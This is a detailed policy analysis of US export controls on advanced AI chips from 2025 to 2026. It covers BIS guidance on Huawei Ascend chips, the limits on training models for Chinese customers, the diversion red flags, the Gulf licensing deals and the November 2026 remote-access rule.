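On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS published three guidance papers: a warning to companies against Huawei's AI chips, a warning to data centers about training AI models for Chinese customers, and a list of signs that a buyer might be a smuggler.

Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that the guidance documents are not regulations. Together, though, they raised the standard for what companies should know, which matters because many export offenses depend on knowledge. BIS cannot create a new prohibition by posting a document on its website, but once it publishes its suspicions, a company will find it hard to claim that it suspected nothing.

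### General Prohibition 10 and Huawei's chips

Most US chip controls restrict the sale of American technology to China, but the Huawei guidance covers chips designed by a Chinese company and applies to buyers everywhere. BIS based it on General Prohibition 10, which bans dealing in an item while knowing of an export violation connected with it. Banned dealings include financing, storing, lending and transporting the item.

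The prohibition covers only items subject to the EAR, so BIS first had to explain why US law covers a Chinese chip. In BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), the argument has four steps:

1. A Chinese company that designs a chip powerful enough for category 3A090 probably uses American software or technology, or has the chip made on equipment derived from American technology. Either is enough to bring the chip under the EAR.
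2. The designer therefore needed a license to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips.
3. Without those licenses, the companies probably broke US law when they designed or made the chip.
4. Anyone who knows this and then buys, uses, finances or services the chip risks violating General Prohibition 10.

The license requirement in the second step applies even if the files and chips never leave China. For example, the EAR can require a license for Huawei to send a design to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. BIS gave another ground for requiring a license when a company is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive items subject to the EAR. For some of these companies, the requirement extends to many foreign-made goods. They include Huawei, which has been on the list since 2019.

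BIS could judge whether the licenses existed because it issues them, and since 2023 it had presumed denial for advanced AI chips going to China. The first step is less certain, because BIS called it likely that American technology had gone into the chips but offered no evidence about any particular one. That was a reasonable assumption in 2025, but the argument won't apply to any advanced chip that Chinese companies someday design and make without American software or equipment.

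For the license requirement, BIS cited a paragraph of section 742.6 that the Diffusion Rule had rewritten to cover the whole world, even though it promised the same day not to enforce the rule. This probably doesn't weaken BIS's argument, because exports to China also needed a license under the older text.

BIS presumed that the prohibition applies to three named chips, the Huawei Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The list is illustrative. As the law firm Freshfields explains, the warning covers any chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds and comes from a developer in a D:5 country or Macau. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The warning could apply to that chip without BIS adding it to the list.

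### Why the presumption matters

A data center in Kuala Lumpur that bought Ascend chips in 2024 could plausibly have said that it did not know how Huawei made them. However, *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, explains that "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. BIS wrote in the guidance that there was "a high probability" that the makers of such chips had needed its permission. In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025), Peter Lichtenbaum, a lawyer at Covington, describes this as notice to companies in the United States and abroad.

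The presumption makes it easier to show what a buyer knew, but if BIS brought a case, it would probably still have to show that Huawei or its manufacturer broke the law.

A buyer can try to rebut the presumption. BIS told companies that, before doing anything with the chips, they should ask their supplier to confirm that BIS had authorized both the transfer of the production technology to the factory and the return of the finished chips. But Huawei is very unlikely to have such licenses, so a buyer who asks will usually learn that it should not go ahead.

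### The change of wording

The Commerce Department first described the guidance more bluntly than BIS had written it. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported the same day that the department said using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within about a week, the department had changed its press release to refer to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips, The Japan Times reported. The revised version is still dated 13 May, so readers have no sign that it replaced an earlier one.

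The change had no legal effect, because a press release does not create or remove obligations. BIS had used the more cautious wording in the guidance itself. On 15 May, Broadband Breakfast (2025) quoted the guidance's warning that using the chips "risks violating" the controls.

The first press release was wrong to treat every use of the Huawei chips as a violation. General Prohibition 10 applies only if someone has broken the export rules in connection with the chip and the user knows it, so a buyer whose supplier had the licenses would not have violated it. The revised warning still covered use outside the United States, and a company in Malaysia faced the same legal risk before and after the revision. According to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, the restrictions covered American and foreign companies and extended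 to financing.

### Who would be at risk

A Malaysian data center that bought 1,000 Ascend 910C chips from Huawei and used them would be squarely within the warning, because BIS has publicly linked those chips to a probable violation. American officials could not simply seize the chips in Malaysia, but they could fine the company or cut it off from American technology. Losing that access would be a serious loss to an operator that also rents out Nvidia chips, while one that planned to use only Chinese hardware would have much less to fear. The guidance therefore gives the United States the most influence over companies that still want to buy American technology.

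The warning also applies to a Chinese company that installs Ascend chips in Beijing, since BIS made no exception for use within China. The legal argument is weaker in that case because General Prohibition 10 refers to items "exported or to be exported", which is an odd description of a chip that Huawei designed, SMIC made and a Beijing company installed. BIS could answer that the transfers within China needed licenses too.

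Enforcing the prohibition evenly in China would be close to impossible. Huawei's Eric Xu said in 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's there, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (*Глава Huawei*, 2026). Even if Xu exaggerated, BIS would be threatening a large part of the country's AI industry. It could more realistically target a few companies, especially those still hoping to buy American chips.

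The prohibition covers anyone who finances the item, including banks. A bank that lends a Malaysian company $20 million to buy Ascend servers knows what the money is for. If the bank makes an ordinary business loan and the borrower later spends some of it on Ascend servers without saying so, the bank probably lacks the necessary knowledge. Banks that do business in dollars or have branches in New York have more to lose from a dispute with Washington than most data centers do, so some will refuse to finance purchases that borrowers are willing to make.

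BIS promised not to take enforcement action against anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyze or evaluate the technical capabilities of "an individual IC", meaning a single integrated circuit. This protects a laboratory that buys one chip to take apart, and it should also protect one that measures the chip's speed. It is less clear whether the promise covers tests of a whole server or cluster, although a prospective customer would mainly want to know how well many chips work together. The promise does not mention the dealer who sells the chip.

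BIS did not discuss customers who rent Ascend chips over a network. Renting computing power had not traditionally counted as an export, but General Prohibition 10 covers more than exports, and running a program on a chip is arguably using it. A customer with American business would be wise to ask which chips its cloud provider has.

### China's response

The guidance came out a day after the United States and China announced a 90-day tariff cut negotiated in Geneva. China's commerce ministry responded that the move would not help long-term, mutually beneficial cooperation, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Chinese government then accused the Trump administration of undermining the Geneva talks, The Japan Times reported.

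On 21 May China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped carry them out, might violate the country's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Companies with business in both countries now faced legal threats from both governments. For example, a Singapore bank that refused to finance an Ascend purchase, citing the BIS guidance, might have reduced its legal risk in the United States but increased it in China.

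### Malaysia and sales abroad

Malaysia soon became the main test of the warning. On 19 May 2025, Deputy Minister Teo Nie Ching announced that the country would deploy Ascend servers nationwide. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day.

The idea returned in September 2026, when Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project meant to give it more control over national data, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company, manages the project.

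Telecompaper also prematurely called this the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reported that Malaysia was evaluating the chip but had not announced a supplier, and that it was unclear how many chips it might buy.

A shortage of American chips cannot fully explain Malaysia's interest. Even if the project had no other costs, its $494 million would buy about 20,000 H100s at Harithas's price of $25,000 each, two-fifths of what the Diffusion Rule would have licensed to the country over three years. Ordinary Malaysian buyers also did not yet need a license. A government that wants control over its data may prefer not to depend on one foreign supplier, especially after the Diffusion Rule showed how quickly Washington could change the terms of supply.

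Malaysia regarded the choice of chips as purely commercial, according to a person familiar with the government's discussions cited in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the Bloomberg report. Huawei was also competing to build an AI data center for the Egyptian government, and Trump officials were working on a rival bid as well as warning against Huawei.

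It is unclear whether BIS has penalized anyone under the guidance. The Bloomberg report mentions American warnings to buyers but no case against one. A case would be difficult to bring, since BIS would need evidence of how Huawei and its suppliers made the chips, and most of that evidence is in China. Adding a buyer to the Entity List would be easier, but listing Telekom Malaysia would be a major diplomatic step.

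By September 2026 Huawei's known business in Ascend chips abroad consisted mostly of bids and plans. In June Mark Chen, the head of its cloud business in Latin America, said only that the company was considering deploying them in the region (Patrick 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). The Straits Times described Malaysia and Egypt as markets Huawei was exploring. Private companies may have bought some quietly, and the guidance gave them good reason not to advertise it.

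The guidance probably contributed to this slow start, but it is hard to say how much, because Huawei's limited output and weaker chips also held sales back.

### Training AI models for Chinese companies

BIS had less legal authority over the rental of American chips. In advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014, it had concluded that supplying computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer could therefore rent H100s in Malaysia without a license.

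BIS (2025) called its policy statement an update to such opinions, but did not declare cloud rental to be an export. It relied on the "catch-all" controls in part 744 of the EAR. These require a license for an item, even one that could normally ship freely, if someone knows that it will serve certain forbidden purposes. The two that matter here are weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. BIS identified three activities that might need a license:

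- supplying advanced AI chips to a cloud company that will use them to train models for a customer with its head office in a D:5 country or Macau;
- changing the use or user of chips that a cloud company already has, so that they train models for such a customer;
- work or support by an American person or company that may assist such training.

In each case, the person must also know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS stated this condition only once, before the list, so a reader who went straight to the list could conclude that training any model for any Chinese company needed a license. The department's press release was also misleading, because it warned about "training and inference" (inference is running a finished model), while the policy statement covers only training.

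The table applies the statement to some examples.

| Activity | License under the policy statement |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian cloud company trains a shopping model for a Chinese retailer | No, unless it knows of a forbidden use |
| It trains a model for a Chinese customer that it knows works for military intelligence | Probably |
| It runs a finished model for that second customer | Not covered, though older controls on such customers might apply |
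| An American engineer helps a Chinese laboratory train a model for weapons design on Huawei chips | Probably, because the engineer is American |

Cloud companies cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask questions. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS repeated that exporters must not "self-blind". But BIS wrote only that access to advanced AI chips "has the potential" to enable military uses, not that Chinese AI models in general were highly likely to be used that way. Its claim about Huawei's chips was much stronger. To have knowledge, a cloud company would still need some evidence about the particular customer, such as its owners, contracts or published research. The company can usually see who is paying and how many chips are in use, but it may not know what the finished model is for.

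The threat to use the Entity List was more serious than the license requirement. BIS wrote that it might list foreign companies that trained models for Chinese customers if the models "could support" military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if the companies had broken no rule. Crowell & Moring compared this to a secondary sanction, which punishes a foreign company for doing business with someone the United States has sanctioned. A Malaysian cloud company listed over a lawful rental could lose its business, because it would need a license for new Nvidia chips and probably for spare parts and some software.

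Such a company could not reliably tell which Chinese customers were safe to serve. It could turn all of them away, or accept them and hope that BIS did not object. The uncertainty lasted until November 2026, when BIS began requiring a license for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies, regardless of what most of their models were for.

### Warning signs of smuggling

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 new red flags for sellers and seven checks to carry out on customers. If a seller ignores a red flag, BIS can use that as evidence that the seller knew something was wrong.

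The red flags fall into a few groups:

- **Past purchases:** the customer bought no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the first controls came in, or it did and has bought far more since.
- **Identity:** the customer has almost no presence online, has an English website that differs suspiciously from its other versions, refuses to identify its parent company, or has an address close to that of a blacklisted organization.
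- **Delivery:** nobody will give the installation address, or the chips are going to a home, a virtual office, a law firm or a freight company.
- **Data center:** the site cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, or a cloud company cannot confirm that its users have no Chinese head office.
- **Destination:** the buyer is in a country where the chips already need a license.

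The flags for past purchases are not very useful alone, because nearly every honest buyer raises one. Demand for AI chips rose enormously after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nearly all of these buyers either started buying after October 2022 or bought much more. The flags are more useful when combined with others. For example, a company registered in 2024 that has a virtual office and will not name its owner deserves suspicion.

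The check on a data center's power supply is harder for a smuggler to get around. If a Singapore company orders 2,000 H100s for a data center in Malaysia, they will arrive as 250 eight-chip servers that draw up to about 2.5 megawatts in total. A building with a half-megawatt supply can run only about 50 of those servers at full load, so the seller should ask where the other 200 are going.

BIS also told sellers that data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers "merit additional scrutiny" because they may be able to rent out enough chips to train models for companies in countries of concern. Ten megawatts would power just under 8,000 H100s, and fewer if that power also has to run the cooling. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 8,000 H100s would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

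BIS gave no reason for choosing 10 megawatts. A building's electrical supply is a convenient measure because a seller can check it more easily than a customer's plans. But newer chips do more computation for each unit of electricity, so a site just below 10 megawatts can hold more computing power every year. The threshold also does little to set a project apart, since Malaysia alone was building enough capacity for about 300 sites of this size.

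For new customers, BIS recommended checking when the company was founded, who owned it, and whether its business fitted the order. It also recommended getting a written statement from the data center that the user was allowed to operate there, backed by a visit or an outside audit. BIS recommended these checks especially for buyers outside country group A:1, most of whose members belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods. Poland and Switzerland are in that group, so the guidance treated them better than the Diffusion Rule had.

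BIS suggested that sellers obtain a promise from cloud companies that would in effect bar them from some work BIS had left legal. In the sample wording, the company attests that it does not provide chips for training AI models on behalf of parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, with no exception for civilian models. A Malaysian company that trains a shopping model for a Chinese retailer could not honestly sign, although it needed no license. BIS wrote that a customer's unwillingness to sign might itself be a red flag.

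In its May 2025 diversion guidance, BIS told sellers to find out whether a customer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in a D:5 country. This supports its claim a year later, in the argument over Chinese subsidiaries abroad, that it had never stopped enforcing the headquarters rule. But in the notice it wanted sellers to give their customers, BIS mentioned only licenses for particular destinations. It did not make clear anywhere in the guidance that a Chinese-owned buyer in Malaysia, for example, needed a license.

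The checks would catch careless smugglers more often than well-funded ones. A well-funded smuggler could rent a suitable building, pass an inspection, take delivery and then move the servers. BIS recommended visits but did not suggest repeating them. The Diffusion Rule would have required approved data centers to account for their chips twice a year, but the guidance placed no such duty on ordinary buyers.

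### The three papers in late 2026

All three guidance documents appear to have remained in effect. In May 2026, Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Bureau of Industry and Security Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10*, still listed the Huawei guidance as adopted, with no later change. The tracker had given the AI training statement the same status in April. In summarizing its November 2026 rule, BIS announced the repeal of the Diffusion Rule but did not mention withdrawing any of the May 2025 guidance.

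The Huawei guidance still has its legal basis, because in November BIS kept the foreign direct product provisions on which it depends. The training statement matters less now that large rentals to Chinese companies need a license under the new rule, but it still applies to smaller rentals and to Americans who help with the training. The diversion guidance needs updating because its red flag for buyers in countries subject to a license requirement refers only to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. In November BIS extended the requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries outside those groups.

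## What was tried in place of the tiers

Between May 2025 and November 2026, BIS licensed chip exports much as it had before the Diffusion Rule. In practice it enforced the 2023 rules, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), so an ordinary company in Malaysia or Poland could buy any number of chips without a license. Exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates needed licenses, so Washington could decide how many chips they got and what to ask for in return.

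Soon after the May 2025 announcement, Jenner & Block listed possible replacements for the rule: stricter worldwide licensing without tiers, an end to the exception for small orders, controls aimed at Southeast Asia, and direct negotiations between governments. Over the next ten months the Commerce Department struck deals with the two Gulf states and drafted rules for the other options, but it published none of the drafts.

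### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump toured the Gulf in the week the department abandoned the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune, reported that his administration might let the Emirates import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. Two days later Freifeld, in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, cited two unnamed sources who said the governments had a preliminary agreement on that number and that the deal might run until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of the chips a year, and American companies building in the Emirates, such as Microsoft and Oracle, would share the rest.

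The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 10-square-mile data-center campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity, which G42 would build and run with American partners, but gave no number of chips. The first large cluster there, Stargate UAE, would use 1 gigawatt. G42 was building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Nellis reported for Reuters that the cluster's first phase would open in 2026, probably with 100,000 Nvidia chips.

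The department only outlined the security terms. The Emirates promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments would improve checks on who used the computing power. They reserved that computing power for large American cloud companies and approved providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers. In June he told Congress that allies in general could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran both the data center and the cloud service connected to it.

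The Emirates also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years, which Fortune (2025) linked to their access to chips. The pledge averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of their annual economic output, which Fortune put at about $540 billion, so it would be surprising if they paid all of it.

The Saudi arrangements centered on Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. According to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Others Strike Deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*, Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 GB300 chips, then several hundred thousand more processors over five years. AMD agreed to invest $10 billion in data centers jointly with Humain, and Amazon planned a $5 billion "AI Zone" with it. These were commercial deals, and exporting the chips still required BIS licenses.

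### Licenses and deliveries

BIS issued the first licenses for the UAE about five months later. NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), another Bloomberg story, valued them at several billion dollars and reported that they were for American customers, including Oracle. A US official said the licenses followed concrete Emirati plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, noted that the first shipments included nothing for G42.

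G42 had to wait until 19 November 2025, when the US Department of Commerce authorized it and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not describe. According to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, Humain had said hours earlier that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, 17 times what the department went on to allow.

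The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reported that the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the arrival of the first batch of advanced chips almost a year after the May agreement. He presumably meant the first under the new partnership, because Microsoft already had more than 21,000 Nvidia processors in the country under Biden-era licenses. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the delivery but gives no quantity.

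Later reports give some idea of the pace:

- In August 2026 CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) described an expansion by Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company. It included a new data center in the United States, so some of the chips may be there.
- In October Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 processors and up to 84 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, starting in the last quarter of 2026. Hancock reports that large-scale deployments were to follow from mid-2027.
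- On 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still listed the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE as expected to operate that year.

War complicated construction. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces, damaging two Amazon data centers in the Emirates. A month later its armed forces named Stargate as a target. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, cited a Reuters report that planners were replacing the campus with smaller sites around the country, some possibly underground. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. Work on Gulf data centers had nevertheless continued, according to the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), and Humain said its plan for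 more than 6 gigawatts was on schedule.

An operator could have met every security condition in the Diffusion Rule and still lost the building to a missile.

### The Gulf numbers beside the 2025 limits

The table compares these quantities with the cap the Diffusion Rule would have set for each country. It treats every chip as a GB300, which has about 3.8 times the TPP of an H100. This is an assumption for Stargate UAE, Humain's plan and the reported Emirati total.

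| Purchase or plan | Chips | H100 equivalents | Multiple of the country cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 13,192 | 49,900 | 1 |
| Nvidia's first sale to Humain, May 2025 | 18,000 | 68,000 | 1.4 |
| License for G42 (Humain's was the same size), November 2025 | 35,000 | 132,000 | 2.7 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase, as reported | 100,000 | 378,000 | 7.6 |
| Humain's plan, November 2025 | 600,000 | 2.3 million | 45 |
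| Emirati total for 2025–2027, as reported | 1.5 million | 5.7 million | 114 |

Each November license alone exceeded even a doubled cap. But under the Diffusion Rule, G42 could also have gone past the cap by obtaining national status. It could then have held 100,000 H100s in the Emirates at the end of 2025 and 170,000 by the spring of 2026, when the first batch arrived. A license for 132,000 is within the second limit. Up to that point, the Trump administration had allowed G42 roughly what the Biden rule would have, provided G42 had passed the published security tests.

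The longer-term plans were much larger. Bloomberg estimated that G42 would receive between 1 million and 1.5 million H100s over the life of the reported deal, three to nearly five times the 2027 ceiling for a company with national status. American companies would have received 1.2 million GB300s over three years. If four of them had split those equally under universal status, each would have needed about 16 million H100-equivalents worldwide to stay below the 7 percent limit for any one country.

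Humain's October plan works out to about 3 kilowatts per processor, including everything else the 84 megawatts has to run. At that rate, a 5-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.6 million chips, close to the reported total for the Emirates. The chips allowed under the country cap would have used about 41 megawatts of that capacity.

### A special status for the Emirates

In July 2026, BIS put part of the Emirati arrangement into a regulation, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The rule moved the country from groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical, biological and missile concerns, to A:5, a list of friendly states. Under the 2023 rules, that move would have ended the license requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement for the Emirates by relying on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, which it had promised not to enforce.

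BIS then exempted a list of buyers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies;
- G42 and Core42, its cloud business;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

These buyers can receive advanced AI chips in the Emirates without a license, and BIS set no limit on the number. The controls on forbidden uses and on Chinese-owned companies still apply.

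The approval under which G42, a state-backed Emirati company, and Core42 receive chips expires on 6 April 2027. BIS said in the preamble that they would have to apply again if they had not become "U.S. companies" by then, but it did not define the phrase. BIS may want an American parent, an American head office or only American incorporation, and each would require a different restructuring.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support for Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran) and its commitment to preventing diversion. It added that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States. Preventing diversion was also one of the two published tests for the first tier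 in 2025, but investment was not.

### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 a Bloomberg report, Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025), described the first known draft of a replacement, a Commerce Department plan to require licenses for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. Officials suspected that smugglers were sending chips on to China from those countries. The department also planned to repeal the Diffusion Rule while keeping the 2023 license requirements. Companies based in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping without a license for a few months, and exemptions would have protected factories that package chips.

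The draft would have been much narrower than the Diffusion Rule. It had no security conditions for data centers abroad and no limits for most of the world. BIS did not extend the license requirement to Malaysia until November 2026, in a different rule.

The second draft went to the opposite extreme. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported in March 2026 that officials had written regulations requiring American approval for virtually all exports of AI chips. Alper and Nellis, who saw a document for Reuters, reported conditions that grew with the size of the installation:

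- Below 1,000 chips, a sale could avoid the license requirement if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster.
- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give the United States assurances.
- For up to 200,000, American export control officers might also visit the site.
- For 200,000 or more, Washington was considering demands for investment in American AI data centers, or for security guarantees.

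Unlike the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, the software condition would have made it harder for a smuggler to combine chips bought through several shell companies. The upper thresholds were also far higher than the country cap. If they counted GB300s, the draft's threshold of 100,000 chips per buyer was 7.6 times what a whole second-tier country could have licensed in three years.

But the draft did not exempt close allies. A German or Japanese company that could have bought unlimited chips under the Diffusion Rule would have needed its government to negotiate with Washington. Saif Khan, a national security official under Biden, told Reuters that the draft could help prevent diversion and make the largest clusters more secure. He also thought its worldwide scope suggested that the administration cared more about bargaining with allies than about security. The Commerce Department's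 reply partly supports that reading. The department rejected any similarity to Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" rule and said it was discussing how to formalize the approach behind its Middle East agreements, in which both countries had agreed to invest in the United States.

BIS withdrew this rule from White House review on 13 March. An American official told Freifeld of Reuters that it had only ever been a draft. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement inside the administration over how to reconcile its AI ambitions with national security. Three days later, according to Fudan University (2026), the department invited industry groups to propose packages of American AI technology under the American AI Exports Program, an export promotion scheme dating from October 2025.

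### Deals between governments compared with published tiers

Under the Diffusion Rule, a buyer in a second-tier country could look up how many chips it might get, which conditions it had to meet and when its allowance would rise. A Saudi buyer in 2026 had to wait for the U.S. and Saudi governments to agree and then for BIS to issue a license. In November 2025, Humain knew it could have 35,000 GB300s but not when it could have more.

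BIS was also poorly placed to handle more individual decisions. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026, found that the bureau had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff, since 2024. Chip industry licenses for allied countries averaged 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, while BIS licenses averaged 38 days in fiscal 2023. A person familiar with the bureau denied that tighter control by political appointees had caused a backlog, and attributed the drop in licenses processed to a government shutdown and fewer applications. The Diffusion Rule would have strained the same staff, though its exceptions would have exempted many small sales and sales to allies from license review.

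The tiers were predictable on paper, but a new administration dropped them after four months. The Gulf agreements have already lasted longer. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals rested on agreements between governments and would survive Jensen Huang's departure as head of Nvidia in November 2026. Winter-Levy agreed that Nvidia would probably honor its contracts, but thought Huang's relationships with Gulf leaders would be hard to replace. A published allowance would not have depended on those relationships.

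The deals gave Washington much more leverage than the Diffusion Rule had. Under the rule, a government could double its country's cap by giving security assurances, but Washington could bargain over little else. In the Gulf, officials held back American companies' licenses until the Emirates had concrete investment plans, then made G42's continued access depend on a change of nationality. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "compute diplomacy" and the November licenses a regulatory precedent.

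The Emirati deal has limits as a precedent. Few governments can offer hundreds of billions of dollars, so Portugal or Kazakhstan could not have copied it. The method also works only where chip exports require a U.S. license. Until exports to Malaysia required one, the United States could press Malaysia to check its imports more closely but could not withhold shipments. Finally, investment need not make the chips more secure. An Emirati investment in a Texas data center does nothing to stop someone from stealing model weights in Abu Dhabi, and a negotiator who wants the investment has a reason to ask for fewer security commitments.

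Outsiders cannot easily tell whether that happened, because the terms are confidential. Nazak Nikakhtar, who ran BIS for a time in Trump's first term, praised Kessler for replacing country caps with "more stringent confidential case-by-case license requirements", in Bloomberg's paraphrase. She may be right that they are more stringent, but nobody outside the negotiations can check the conditions on G42's license for gaps, as critics could with the conditions BIS published in the Diffusion Rule.

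The most detailed public description comes from the Emirati embassy, which has an interest in reassuring Americans. It says G42 is testing a system that is supposed to track every workload on its clusters cryptographically and show American officials, in real time, who is using the chips. If the system works, it would give officials far more information than the Diffusion Rule's half-yearly chip counts, and could detect a Chinese customer renting computing power, which those counts could not. But Jacob Helberg, the State Department official whom the embassy quotes in support of the system, called it a "voluntary framework", which suggests G42 could stop using it without breaking a license condition.

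Case-by-case decisions also leave more room for favoritism. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to block nearly every license, and that he told companies that complained of delays to call him to get a license approved. A large chipmaker can make that call more easily than a small exporter. Bloomberg also reported that Lutnick often demanded the final say, but the person familiar with the bureau said this was false.

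The July 2026 rule gives named companies an advantage over their competitors. Amazon can ship chips to its Emirati data centers without a license, while an American cloud company that is not on the rule's list must ask BIS to be added. Anthropic, which had supported the Diffusion Rule, is not on the list, though it may never have asked. BIS also promised, without giving a reason, to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. The commerce secretary decides requests to join the list after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which sat on the committee that approved data centers under the 2024 program, have no stated role.

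Published tiers did not rule out favoritism either. BIS never explained how it chose the first-tier countries, and critics thought the rule favored the largest American cloud companies. But the countries and companies that lost out could see how BIS had treated them and file comments objecting to it. A company that BIS leaves off the Emirati list has much less to contest, because the rule sets no separate criteria for approving chip buyers.

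## The November 2026 rule on five countries and remote access

On 19 November 2026, eighteen months after promising a rule to replace the tiers, BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule that took effect the same day. It repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and required licenses for advanced AI chips going to five more countries. It also restricted data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies whose head office or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.

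In its press release, BIS credited the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS staff will have to interpret terms they did not draft, several of which are unclear.

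Following an executive order, BIS also used "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", the term in its earlier rules, but the chips are the same.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS rescinded the worldwide license requirement, on which the rest of the Diffusion Rule depended. The country caps were a policy for reviewing those licenses, so they no longer had a purpose. BIS also deleted the classification for model weights, 4E091, and several license exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster. The Diffusion Rule had created three exceptions and BIS kept the one for manufacturers, so the two it removed must be AIA, for first-tier buyers, and LPP, for small orders. License requirements based on destination again covered the older country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus the five new countries.

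Under the manufacturing exception, packaging plants and server factories in Malaysia and Singapore now don't need a license for each delivery. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product provisions, and the new control on data centers depends on that reach. If the provisions applied only to restricted countries, US law might not cover a server shipped from Taiwan to a data center in Ireland that planned to rent it to a Chinese company.

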